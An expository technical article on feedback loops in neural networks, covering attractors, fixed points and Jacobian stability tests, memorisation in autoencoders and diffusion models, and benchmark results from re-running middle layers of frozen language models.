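# Feeding a language model's outputs and activations back into it: attractors, lost content and what they show about internal representations

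## How a feedback loop works and what an attractor is

A language model normally takes in text and predicts what comes next. In a feedback loop, an experimenter feeds text the model has produced, or a vector of numbers from inside it, back into the same model as the next input, and repeats this many times. Many loops end in a state that no longer changes or in a short cycle of states, and by then much of the original input has been lost. The end states and the losses are evidence about how the model represents things internally, but they are easy to over-interpret, because a rule that acts on a single number and represents nothing can settle in the same way. Unlike experiments that train a new model on an older model's output, a feedback loop leaves the weights (the numbers a model learns) unchanged and alters only the state that passes through them.

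### One pass through a language model

A model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and swaps each token for a vector. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer has two parts: attention, which mixes information from earlier positions into the vector at a given position, and a feed-forward network, which transforms each position's vector by itself. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its result:

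h ← h + Attention(Norm(h)), then h ← h + FeedForward(Norm(h))

The running vector h is the residual stream. Any vector the model computes while processing its input is an activation, or hidden state. In this common arrangement, called pre-norm, Norm rescales h to a standard length before each part uses it, so each part's output depends on the direction of h and hardly at all on its length.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling rule picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text, so ordinary text generation is already a feedback loop. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Other rules draw at random according to these probabilities, which a setting called temperature can sharpen or flatten.

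### The loop map and its attractors

Write h(t) for the state after t passes and F for everything that happens between one state and the next. The loop is then

h(t+1) = F(h(t))

The loop map F includes the model, the prompt, the sampling rule and any rescaling the experimenter applies to a vector before returning it. Changing the prompt from "paraphrase this" to "summarise this" therefore gives a different map even if the model stays the same, and the two maps may have quite different end states.

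The state must contain everything the next step depends on. For Huginn, a model trained to apply the same layers repeatedly, *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) defines the state as the hidden vectors at all token positions together with the stored intermediate results that attention reads. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) uses a looser description, treating ordinary generation as a map from the residual stream at one layer to itself, with token sampling included in the map. This is a useful approximation, but the next vector also depends on the earlier text and on which token is randomly sampled, so a single vector is not strictly a state.

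A fixed point is a state h* with F(h*) = h*. A limit cycle is a set of states that the loop visits in turn, over and over; a 2-cycle has two states. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines an attractor as a set of states with a neighbourhood around it such that every run starting in the neighbourhood comes arbitrarily close to the set as t grows. The attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all starting states from which runs approach it. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) applies the term "attractor" to fixed points, stable regions and bounded sets in which the state keeps moving, provided that nearby states move toward them.

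Whether an observer sees a fixed point or a cycle can also depend on where in the loop they measure the vector. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) proves that when a block of several layers reaches a fixed point, each layer inside it reaches its own fixed point. These points can differ between layers, so the vector may follow the same closed path through the block on every pass.

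### Three loops on a single number

Take h → 0.5h + 1. From a start of 10 the states are 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on; from −6 they are −2, 0, 1, 1.5. Both runs approach 2, and so does every other, because

h(t) = 2 + 0.5^t × (h(0) − 2)

After t passes, the difference between two runs is 0.5^t times their starting difference, so two runs that began 16 apart differ by less than 0.016 after ten passes. The end state, 2, depends only on the constants 0.5 and 1, so someone who sees only the end state can learn something about the rule but nothing about the start.

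This loop is a contraction, meaning that there is a constant L below 1 such that ‖F(a) − F(b)‖ ≤ L‖a − b‖ for any two states a and b, where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Here L is 0.5. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a contraction of a complete space into itself (ordinary vector space is complete) has exactly one fixed point, and every run converges to it. The distance to the fixed point shrinks at least as fast as L^t. *Solve the Loop* (2026) applies this bound to looped language models, assuming that the model's block of layers contracts in some region around the fixed point, but notes that nothing guarantees this for an arbitrary trained block.

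Replacing the constant with an input x, added at every pass, gives the loop h → 0.5h + x, which settles at 2x from any start. If x is 3 it settles at 6, and if x is −1 it settles at −2. The start is lost as before, but x survives because the loop receives it again at each pass. This is called input re-injection, and it means a settled state can contain the input. *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that a network loses its input if the input enters only as the loop's starting state and the end state does not depend on that start. Later work on models trained to loop their own layers measures how much re-injection helps. Re-injection does not guarantee that the input survives intact. For example, the loop h → 0.5h + x² settles at 2x², from which nobody can recover the sign of x.

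In the loop h → −2 tanh(h), the state always lies between −2 and 2 after one pass, because tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Zero is a fixed point, but from a start of 0.1 the states run −0.20, 0.39, −0.75, 1.27, −1.71, 1.87, −1.91, and then alternate between values near 1.915 and −1.915. Every start except zero ends in this 2-cycle. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) points out that the state of a looped transformer can also stay within bounds without settling at a fixed point. The cycle preserves only one bit of information about the start, its sign, which the state has again after every even number of passes.

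### The Jacobian test

Zero is a fixed point of −2 tanh(h), but runs move away from it because the slope there is −2. Near zero, the map is almost exactly −2h, so each pass doubles a small displacement and flips its sign. At the fixed point of 0.5h + 1, the slope is 0.5, so each pass halves the displacement.

For a vector, the Jacobian matrix J takes the place of the slope. Its entries are the rates at which each number in F(h) changes with each number in h. A small displacement d from a fixed point becomes roughly Jd after one pass and J^t d after t passes, so the eigenvalues of J (the factors by which it scales certain directions) determine whether the displacement grows or shrinks. If all of them are below 1 in absolute value, small displacements die out and the fixed point is an attractor. If any is above 1 in absolute value, some displacements grow. If the largest absolute value is exactly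 1, the test is inconclusive. For a 2-cycle, the same test applies to two passes together. The slope of −2 tanh(h) is about −0.17 at both points of the cycle, so the slope over two passes is the product, about 0.03, which is far enough below 1 to make the cycle firmly stable.

The largest absolute eigenvalue, the spectral radius, also determines how quickly the loop converges. With a spectral radius of 0.5, an error shrinks a thousandfold in ten passes, while with 0.99 the same reduction takes almost 700. *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* (Fumero, Moschella and colleagues, 2025) uses the spectral radius to estimate how many passes a loop needs in autoencoders, which are networks that compress an input and rebuild it. Their attractors are sometimes stored training examples.

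A language model's Jacobian J is too large to write out in full. A text of 1,024 tokens with 768 numbers per position gives a state of 786,432 numbers and a Jacobian with about 600 billion entries. Yang and colleagues instead multiply a trial vector by J and measure how much it stretches. Repeating the multiplication would approximate the largest eigenvalue, but during training they use only one step, which gives a noisy estimate.

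The eigenvalue test is local and describes only long-run behavior. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has both eigenvalues at 0.5, but in one step it turns the displacement (0, 1) into (10, 0.5), increasing its length from 1 to about 10 when the eigenvalues alone would suggest 0.5. Contraction is a stricter condition because it rules out even temporary stretching in any direction, and loops often settle without meeting it. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) demonstrates this with a tanh loop on eight numbers, in which the gain sets the strength of the feedback. Banach's condition guarantees convergence for a gain below 0.117, but the loop settled at gains up to 0.25 and wandered from 0.30 onward. At 0.25, its steps shrank overall but briefly grew again around the eighth pass.

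### Loops with random sampling

When the sampling rule draws tokens at random, one state can have many successors, and a run may never stop moving. What can settle is the probability of finding the loop in each state. Suppose a loop has only two possible texts, A and B. From A it moves to B with probability 0.1, and from B to A with probability 0.3; otherwise it stays put. If p is the present probability of A, the probability of A after the next pass is

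0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.6p + 0.3

This is again a contraction on a single number. The number converges to 0.75 from any starting value, whose influence shrinks to 0.6^t after t passes. The probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 form the stationary distribution, which takes the place of a fixed point. With finitely many texts, there is exactly one such distribution if the loop can get from any text to any other, and the probabilities converge to it unless the loop cycles through groups of texts in a fixed order. Convergence can be very slow, so a text that the loop leaves once in ten thousand passes will look like an attractor in any experiment of ordinary length.

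Greedy decoding removes randomness, so each text has exactly one successor. If texts also have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, and the loop must eventually produce a text it has produced before and repeat from then on. This could take a very large number of passes, because a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens allows more than 10^4,600 different texts of 1,024 tokens. A cycle is therefore an informative finding when it is short and the loop reaches it within a few passes.

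### Measuring whether a loop has settled

The usual measure for vectors is the relative residual, ‖F(h) − h‖/‖h‖, which is the size of the next step as a share of the state's length. *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) averages it over 1,000 sequences, for 32 passes of Huginn and 15 passes of Parcae, a family of smaller looped models, and reports that it falls with depth in all of them. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* computes the ratio for each token separately in Huginn and counts a token as settled once the ratio stays below 2 per cent for the rest of the observation. It shows that tokens in the same text settle at different depths, and that later tokens sometimes settle before earlier ones.

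Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, ignores their length. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine similarity of 1, although the step from the first to the second has a relative residual of 100 per cent. This disagreement matters in pre-norm loops, where the length of the state tends to grow without limit, as Yang and colleagues observe. Kolokolov (2026), in *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers*, ran small models for more than the two passes per block used in training and found that the direction of the residual stream settled while its length kept growing. Judged by the relative residual alone, the loop did not appear to converge. Cosine similarity is the better guide there because later layers use only the direction, but the models' predictions got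 worse as the direction settled.

For text, the simplest measure is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. It detects exact repetition but not similar meaning, so experimenters often add the cosine similarity between vectors that represent the two texts' content. With any of these measures, detecting a cycle requires comparing states more than one pass apart. In the 2-cycle of −2 tanh(h), each state differs from the previous one by 200 per cent but is identical to the one two passes back.

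Comparing runs from different starting states tests directly whether any trace of the start survives. Anil and colleagues run a loop on two inputs, then rerun it on each input from the other input's end state. For each input, they compute the cosine similarity between the old and new end states. A score near 1 means that the starting state no longer affects the end state. The input may not affect it either, so one also has to check whether different inputs still lead to different end states.

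Small steps alone do not prove an attractor. The loop h → h + 1, which Anil and colleagues give as a case where the start matters, has no fixed point. Starting from 0, the relative residual is under 2 per cent after 51 passes and still falling, because h keeps growing while the step stays at 1. Two runs that start 10 apart stay 10 apart. Steps can also be small far from a fixed point if convergence is slow. Huang and colleagues show that the distance to a fixed point is at most the residual divided by 1 − L, if the map contracts by a factor L in that region. With L at 0.5 the state is within two residuals of the fixed point, but with L at 0.99 it may be a hundred residuals away. Even a step of zero does not prove an attractor, since the map h → −2 tanh(h) has a fixed point at 0 but moves every nearby state away from it.

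In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026), all 64 looped pilot models had relative steps below 1 per cent over the last third of their passes on problems they solved, which is consistent with a contraction. But the paper also proves that once a run has reached a fixed point, measurements on its tail don't constrain how the map behaves away from that run, which is what determines whether the fixed point is an attractor.

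A perturbation test checks whether the state a loop settles into is an attractor. The experimenter lets the loop settle, displaces the state by a known amount, resumes the loop, and measures the distance to the old end state or to an undisturbed run. In the loop 0.5h + 1, a push from 2 to 3 gives 2.5, 2.25, 2.125, and the state returns to 2. In the loop h + 1, the displacement never shrinks. At the zero of −2 tanh(h), a push of 0.001 sends the state into the 2-cycle within about fifteen passes. Larger pushes show how far the basin extends.

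Researchers have run similar tests across the layers of ordinary models, which is a looser case because each layer is a different map. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) moved the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, to points on a grid. After displacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, the stream tended to come back toward its undisturbed course, but after displacements at layer 0 or layer 31 it often ended far off. Layer 31 is the last layer, so a stream displaced there has little chance to come back. They used one prompt and a two-dimensional view of 4,096 dimensions, and they cautiously call what they found a "pseudo-attractor". *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that after a vector is injected, the cosine similarity to the undisturbed stream climbs back toward 1 and the displacement along the injected direction decays. Neither result quite establishes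 a return, which would require the total distance between the two streams to shrink. Cosine similarity also rises when later layers add the same long vectors to both streams, and a displacement that fades in one direction may have moved into others.

### What goes round the loop

Some loops feed a vector back into the model, as when an experimenter runs a block of layers again on its own output or carries a hidden state into the next step in place of a token. The state can then change by arbitrarily small amounts, so the Jacobian test applies. Other loops feed back text, as when a model continues its own writing, paraphrases its last paraphrase, retells a story, or answers another model. The smallest change is then one token and there is no Jacobian in the ordinary sense, so the analysis uses edit distance and stationary distributions instead.

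In a few loops, one model describes an activation in words and another rebuilds an activation from the description. These loops can lose content even without an attractor, because a token holds far less information than a vector. A token from a vocabulary of 32,768 carries at most 15 bits, while a vector of 768 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 12,288 bits, or about 800 tokens' worth. Much of that is surely redundant, but a short description must still leave things out. This loss should happen mainly on the first pass, whereas a contraction keeps removing content on later passes, so measuring what remains after each pass can distinguish the two.

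## Autoencoders run on their own output

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. Its output has the same form as its input, so an experimenter can feed it back in. Hopfield networks, a type of memory dating from 1982, already retrieved stored content by running in a loop. The designer builds an energy function whose low points are the patterns to store, and the network recovers a pattern from a damaged copy by moving downhill on that function step by step. Work from 2019 and 2020 found that ordinary training can give autoencoders a similar memory without anyone designing it in.

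### Training images as attractors

In the best-known experiment, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (*Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, 2020) trained an autoencoder with 10 layers of 1,024 units on 500 images from ImageNet-64, a collection of small photographs. They minimised the squared difference between each image x and the network's output F(x) until the error was at most 10^-8, so all 500 images were in effect fixed points. To test whether the images were also attractors, they computed the Jacobian at each one. Every eigenvalue was below 1 in absolute value, which means that all 500 were attractors. This is surprising in a space with so many dimensions. If each eigenvalue of an arbitrary map were as likely to lie above 1 as below it, a fixed point in d dimensions would be an attractor with a probability of only 1/2^d.

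The researchers then damaged the training images with random noise or coloured squares and started the loop from the damaged versions. Even when half of an image was corrupted, the loop recovered the original far more often than it would have by chance. Some damaged images ended at a different training image, because the damage had moved them into its basin. To look for other attractors, the researchers started the loop from 40,000 test images and 20,000 inputs of pure noise, and found none. Such a search can miss attractors with very small basins, and some of their other networks did have attractors that matched no training image.

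An autoencoder can reproduce its training images perfectly without making them attractors. The function F(x) = x, for example, fits any training set without error but leaves every point where it is, so nothing moves toward the training images. For a network with one hidden layer and a single training example, Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove that infinitely many weight settings return the example exactly without making it an attractor. The training method affects how many examples become attractors. In networks of one fixed size trained on 100 images, plain gradient descent made between 5 and 34 of the images attractors, depending on the activation function, while RMSprop, which adapts the step size for each weight, made between 49 and 100 of them attractors. Network depth also affects the number. With 512 units per layer, a network of depth 6 stored 12 of 100 handwritten digits as attractors,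 and one of depth 31 stored 99. The proof that training produces an attractor covers only a single example with specially chosen starting weights, so the evidence for larger training sets is experimental.

### Why one pass looks like copying

A map on a single number shows how a network can copy its input well and still have memorised its training data. Suppose the training examples are the whole numbers and the trained map is

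F(x) = x − 0.05 sin(2πx)

F(x) = x at every whole number, and the slope there is about 0.69, so the whole numbers are attractors. Between them, one pass changes x by at most 0.05, so an observer who checks the output once will conclude that the map copies its input. These small errors all move x toward the nearest whole number, and they add up over repeated passes. Starting from 0.3, x is 0.25 after one pass, 0.013 after ten and 0.0003 after twenty.

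The same thing happened in a network that Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained on 2,000 handwritten digits. One pass reconstructed 58,000 digits outside the training set well, with an average error of 0.0135, but repeated passes led to training digits. An earlier paper, *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders* (Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues, 2019), proves that for any training set and any error above zero, there is a two-layer network that reconstructs typical data with less than that error and has every training example as an attractor. The theorem shows that such a network exists, but not that training would find it.

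Memorisation is sometimes visible after a single pass. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a 14-layer network on just 20 digits, the digits became such strong attractors that one pass turned arbitrary images into training digits.

### The same loop on compressed codes

Most autoencoders consist of an encoder E, which compresses an image x into a shorter vector z (the latent code), and a decoder D, which rebuilds the image from the code. Instead of feeding images back, Fumero and colleagues iterate the map

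f(z) = E(D(z))

which decodes a code and encodes the result again. If the network returns an image x exactly, then D(E(x)) = x, and so f(E(x)) = E(x). The code of a perfectly reconstructed image is therefore a fixed point of f.

They give several reasons why f should bring nearby codes closer together. Networks tend to shrink differences even before training. In 12 untrained vision networks, each with ten random initialisations, the outputs varied less than the random inputs. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, adds to this during training. A network with ordinary activation functions can stretch a small displacement by at most the product of its layers' stretching factors, and smaller weights reduce those factors. Training on noisy or partly masked images has a similar effect because the network must map many variants of an image to the same output. These tendencies don't guarantee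 contraction. A network can reduce variance on average and still stretch some directions, and accurate reconstruction works against contraction because the network has to keep different images apart.

The paper also proves, under certain assumptions, that each pass moves z toward codes that are more common in the data, and that the end state is a local peak of the codes' density. One assumption is that f is a contraction on a convex region containing all its fixed points, so f can have only one. For a network with many attractors, the result can therefore apply at best to the area around each attractor separately.

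### From memorisation to generalisation

Fumero and colleagues trained 30 autoencoders on three collections of small images, with codes of 2 to 512 numbers, to see how attractors change with a network's capacity. They ran each autoencoder in a loop, starting from the training images, then decoded the end states and measured the cosine similarity between each decoded attractor and the closest training image. With codes of 2 to 16 numbers, the attractors closely resembled training images and the networks reconstructed new images poorly. With longer codes, reconstruction improved and the attractors resembled training images less.

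The network memorised images here because its code was too short to represent many different ones, whereas in the 500-image experiment the cause was far more capacity than the data required. In a separate test with a code length of 128, training on fewer images also increased memorisation. We therefore cannot tell whether a network had too much capacity or too little just because an attractor looks like a training image.

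A similar shift happened as one autoencoder was trained on handwritten digits. At first, every run ended at the same attractor. As training went on, the attractors grew in number and looked less like individual training images, and the error on new digits fell. The attractors reached from noise also became more like those reached from training images, but the paths from the two kinds of starting point became easier to tell apart. So the path can preserve information about the starting point that is lost at the attractor.

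*Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders* (2026) reports a related pattern for the Ising model, a model from physics in which each small magnet on a grid points up or down. Early in training, the loop reached a fixed point after one pass. Later, the codes that kept drifting were mainly those of improbable grids, with about as many magnets up as down. This is consistent with the idea that a trained autoencoder keeps common inputs more stable than rare ones.

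### Starting from noise

The loop can also run without any data, as Fumero and colleagues showed with the autoencoder in the image generator Stable Diffusion, which translates between images and codes. They drew 4,096 random codes and iterated f from each. They then took 500 images from each of six collections, including satellite and medical pictures, and approximated each image's code as a weighted sum of a limited number of the end states, called attractors. The error was lower than with the same number of random vectors at right angles to one another.

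The attractors therefore contain something the network has learned, but random vectors are an easy baseline to beat. A stricter comparison would use noise passed through f once, since a single pass also leaves traces of the weights. The attractors decode to textures and geometric patterns without recognisable objects, even though the autoencoder reconstructs photographs well. If each pass makes a small error and the map contracts only weakly, the errors can move the state a long way before it settles.

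In another experiment, the researchers used the path as well as the end state to detect images from outside the training distribution of ViT-MAE, a vision model that learns to fill in hidden patches of an image. They computed the attractors of 2,000 training images, then scored each new image by the average distance between its path and those attractors. With the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of images from the training distribution, the score wrongly accepted 26 to 30 per cent of images from four other collections. A method based on the distance to training images in the model's ordinary features accepted 35 to 100 per cent. On a collection of plant and animal photographs, though, a feature distance that corrects for the spread of the data came within about one percentage point of the path score.

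### Loops in image generators

Stable Diffusion generates pictures with a denoiser, which learns to recover a clean image from a noisy one. Replacing an image entirely with noise before denoising it would make each pass independent of the last. Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, therefore only partially noise the image at each pass. They find that runs can stay near memorised training images for thousands of passes, though with too little noise they end in featureless images or simple oscillating patterns.

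López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026), in *From Modes to Memories*, add no noise at all. They tell the denoiser to assume a fixed noise level σ and feed its output back. For a mathematically exact denoiser, one pass replaces x with a weighted average of the training images x_i:

F(x) = Σ w_i(x) x_i, with w_i(x) proportional to exp(−‖x − x_i‖² / 2σ²)

The average gives nearby images more weight, and σ determines how quickly that weight falls with distance. When σ is very small, each training image is a separate attractor. As σ grows, neighbouring attractors merge until only one remains, near the average of all the data. The attractors are exactly the peaks of the data's density after blurring at scale σ.

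A trained network only approximates this formula. To test how far the theory applies to trained networks, the researchers trained a model on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, with some images repeated up to 800 times. For each image, they found the largest σ at which the loop stayed close to it. The median σ was 0.142 for images that occurred once and 0.137 for images outside the training set, but more than 1 for images that occurred at least eight times. The repeated images were true fixed points, and raising the limit from 50 to 500 passes did not change the result for the most frequent ones. Images that occurred once drifted away slowly, so they could have looked like attractors in a short run.

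### What training for reconstruction guarantees

These experiments can reveal something about what a network has learned because its training objective directly concerns the loop. An autoencoder's training minimises ‖F(x) − x‖, which is the size of the step the loop takes from x. Training therefore pushes the data toward being fixed points, which are inputs the network reconstructs perfectly. Whether nearby states move toward a fixed point depends on the solution that training found. A denoiser's objective is similarly related to the loop, since it learns to return the clean image behind a noisy one. However, an attractor need not resemble any image in the data, as the textures from Stable Diffusion show.

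An ordinary language model has no such guarantee. Its training compares the output at each position with the next token, which doesn't require the last layer's output vector to equal the first layer's input vector.

Two language models can make identical predictions but behave differently in a loop. Suppose a model uses one table to turn tokens into vectors and a separate one to turn the final vector into token scores. Reversing the sign of the final vector and of every entry in the second table leaves all scores unchanged, and so the training loss as well. But a loop that feeds the final vector back now applies −F instead of F. If the vector were a single number, 0.5h + 1, which settles at 2, would become −0.5h − 1, which settles at −2/3. Reversing the sign of an autoencoder's output would ruin the reconstruction. This particular change is not possible in a language model that shares one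 table for both steps, but training still never compares the final vector with the first.

A network trained to predict the next item can learn a meaningful loop if its training data form one. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to map each of 389 frames of the cartoon *Steamboat Willie* to the next frame, and the last frame back to the first. When they iterated the network from random noise, it played the film over and over. They trained a small recurrent network in the same way on the words of a 13-word sentence, and it repeated the sentence indefinitely when they always chose its most probable next word. In both cases, the training data included a step from the end back to the beginning, which ordinary text does not contain.

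Fumero and colleagues also tried their method on two small language models, Qwen3-0.6B and SmolLM2. For each of 1,000 texts, they fed the last layer's vectors back into the first layer 300 times. The steps between successive vectors became smaller and the vectors stayed bounded, which suggests contraction. They consider this preliminary evidence and leave it to later work to determine what attractors, if any, these loops have.

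## Running the middle layers of a finished model again

Fumero and colleagues fed a language model's last-layer vectors back into its first layer, although training never requires those vectors to match the first layer's inputs. Repeating a few middle layers disrupts the model less, because the vectors that enter and leave a middle block are much more alike. Experimenters can do this to a frozen model, which is a finished model whose weights they don't change. Some of these loops raise benchmark scores slightly and others ruin the model's performance, depending mostly on how much each pass changes the vectors.

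### How the loop works

Suppose a model has N layers, numbered 0 to N − 1, and the experimenter chooses to repeat the block from layer a to layer b. Layers 0 to a − 1 run once. The block then runs K times, with each run's output vectors, one for each token position, becoming the next run's input. Finally, layers b + 1 to N − 1 run once and the model predicts the next token. With K = 1 this is the ordinary model. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, running layers 15 to 18 three times passes the text through 44 layers with no added weights.

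The residual stream makes it possible to run the middle layers again. Its vector has the same number of entries at every layer, so any layer can take any other layer's output as input. More importantly, layers only add to the stream, which the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes as a shared memory. A few layers therefore change only part of it, so the output of layer 18 still resembles layer 15's usual input.

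During text generation, attention at each layer reads results stored from earlier tokens. Every extra pass through a layer would store another set for the same token. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, discard what the repeated passes store, then run the block once more to store a single set. When they stored nothing for the looped layers, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 38.2 per cent of a set of programming problems, compared with 61.6 per cent without looping.

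### Which layers tolerate repetition

*Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a frozen model depends on the usual order of its layers by skipping single layers and swapping neighbouring ones in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. These changes harmed the model when made to the first or last few layers, but did little harm in the middle. The vectors at the middle layers also had high cosine similarity to one another, which suggests that these layers represent content in a shared way.

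The middle layers are not interchangeable, though. When Sun and colleagues replaced a stretch of them with copies of layer 16, so that layer ran many times in a row, scores quickly fell to the level of guessing. This did more damage than any other variant they tried, including leaving the layers out. Running the middle layers in reverse or random order did less damage than leaving them out, so a layer can still contribute something useful when it runs out of order.

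Another variant did much better. The researchers ran M middle layers side by side on the same input, averaged the outputs and fed the average back through the same layers. Three rounds gave better results than one, and the best number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to M. This may be because averaging divides the sum of the layers' updates by M, so one round moves the state only about 1/M as far as running the layers in sequence, and further rounds make up the difference.

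### Loops that use the full output

In the simplest loop, often called naive looping, the full output of each pass becomes the next input. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Gemma 2 2B, using three passes and every possible pair of first and last layers for the loop. The benchmark was WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can identify what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. The ordinary model answered 68.75 per cent correctly. Every looped version did worse, and some fell almost to chance. The researchers think that looping pushes activations outside the range the later layers were trained on, but they infer this from the loss of accuracy, not from measurements of the activations.

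Chen and colleagues found similar harm when four naive passes through a middle block of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lowered its average over 16 tasks by 10.21 percentage points. Its perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, rose from about 13 to 1,054, roughly equivalent to choosing among 1,054 equally likely words instead of 13. They observed the shift directly in a toy network whose looped state has only two numbers. As the number of passes grew, the end states moved out of the region where the final part of the network gives accurate answers. The mean squared error rose from 0.015 without a loop to 2.88 after two passes and 335 after eight.

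One extra naive pass does not always hurt. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that repeating layers 18 to 22 of Qwen3-8B raised its accuracy on questions from six subject areas of MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. Accuracy collapsed when the repeated block spanned layer 6, where the similarity between layers also changes sharply. These results come from one model on one benchmark, and layers 18 to 22 were the best of the blocks tried, so chance may explain some of the gain. Training history may also matter, since *From Growing to Looping* (2026) finds that repeating middle blocks consistently helps models whose layers were added in stages during training.

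### Loops with smaller steps

Chen and colleagues avoid the damage by shortening each step. If g(x) is the block's output for the state x, its update is g(x) − x. They apply only a fraction 1/K of the update at each of K passes:

x ← x + (g(x) − x)/K

If a block multiplies a single number by 1.5, an ordinary pass starting from 10 gives 15, and three naive passes give 33.75. Three damped passes each multiply by 1 + 0.5/3 and give 15.88, close to the ordinary result. The full method keeps the state closer still by mixing the damped result with the ordinary output. With equal weights, the result is 15.44.

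The justification comes from differential equations, which specify how fast a point moves at each location. Euler's method approximates its path with a series of straight steps. Chen and colleagues treat an ordinary pass through the block as one Euler step of length 1. Naive looping takes K steps of that length and overshoots, while damped looping covers the original distance in K shorter steps, which should follow the path more accurately.

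They tested seven model families. The table shows some of the larger gains and the average for a small base model, in per cent correct.

| Model | Layers | K | Benchmark | No loop | Damped loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 15–18 | 3 | MMLU-Pro | 57.14 | 59.79 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 15–18 | 3 | GPQA-Main (graduate-level science) | 33.71 | 35.71 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 13–16 | 3 | ARC-Challenge (school science) | 48.29 | 50.59 |
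| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 22–24 | 2 | CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 78.71 | 79.85 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 12–15 | 2 | Average of 16 tasks | 55.60 | 56.11 |

Scores rose by more than 0.3 points in 27 of 45 model-benchmark combinations, changed by at most 0.3 points in 12, and fell by more than that in 6. The looped block has to be short. With K = 2 on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, looping a block of four layers raised the score by 0.55 points, looping six lowered it by 0.82, and looping all 28 halved it.

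Lys and colleagues also obtained gains when they limited how far the state moved. Their most reliable rule feeds the block the average of all states so far, including the one from an ordinary pass. They used WinoGrande to choose which layers to repeat (10 to 13 for Gemma 2 2B, and similar relative depths for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B) and kept the same layers for the other benchmarks. Accuracy rose in 12 of 17 comparisons, stayed the same in one and fell in four, three of them with Llama. The largest gain was 0.98 points, on school mathematics problems with Gemma 2 2B.

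The two papers agree that naive looping usually makes the model worse and that loops which stay close to the ordinary pass can help a little. They appear to conflict only if one compares the naive loops in the first paper with the damped loops in the second.

It is harder to judge how real the gains are. None of the 17 changes that Lys and colleagues report for averaging exceeds the stated error margin, though that margin is too wide for comparing two runs on the same questions. Their control is more convincing. Random noise of the same size as the loop's effect never raised accuracy by more than 0.04 points, so the direction in which the loop moves the state seems to matter. On GPQA-Main, which has 448 questions, the two-point gain in the table is nine more correct answers. Chen and colleagues describe a single recipe without tuning for each benchmark, but their appendix lists the best setting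 found in each case, and the layers and K vary even within one model. Picking the best of several settings inflates a gain. In a separate search, two blocks that gained about 1 point on the 16-task average lost more than 1 point on a larger exam.

The fairest test is on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, because the researchers chose in advance which layers to loop. Across 19 tasks, damped looping with K = 2 raised accuracy by at most 1.14 points on eight measures and lowered it by 1.51 points on a harder subset of GPQA.

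The evidence supports the method better than it supports the explanation from differential equations. Training adapted the later layers to the output of one full step, so a more accurate solution doesn't necessarily give them a better input. In the toy network, two damped passes raised the error from 0.015 to 0.36, though naive looping raised it far more. If the explanation were right, more accurate ways of solving the equation should have helped language models further, but on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, three of them scored 0.65 to 0.92 points below simple damping, which is worse than not looping at all. A simpler explanation is that damping works because it keeps the state near its usual range.

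Two models in the table are mixtures of experts, in which each layer sends a token to a few of its many sub-networks. When the whole block repeats, a slightly changed vector may go to different sub-networks on each pass. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend repeating each layer K times before moving on to the next. This turned Moonlight's loss of 1.45 points on the science exam ARC-Challenge into a gain of 0.51, but it turned Qwen1.5-MoE's gain of 1.00 on another benchmark into a loss of 1.40. Repeating the whole block gave the best results for both mixture models in the table.

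Training can adapt a finished model to looping its middle layers, but Shen, Zhao and Li (2026) find in *One Model, Two Paths* that this can make the model's ordinary single pass worse, because the looped and single passes use the same weights.

### Whether the repeated block settles

Damping leaves the fixed points of the block where they are, since x + (g(x) − x)/K equals x exactly when g(x) = x. But it can change which of them are attractors. If the undamped map has an eigenvalue λ at a fixed point, the damped map has the eigenvalue

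1 − 1/K + λ/K

The loop −2 tanh(h) has λ = −2 at zero. Damping with K = 3 changes this value to 0, so the loop settles at zero instead of ending in a 2-cycle. The same damping only lowers an eigenvalue of 1.5 to about 1.17, and no amount of damping can lower a real eigenvalue from above 1 to below 1. The attractors of a damped loop therefore depend partly on the damping rule.

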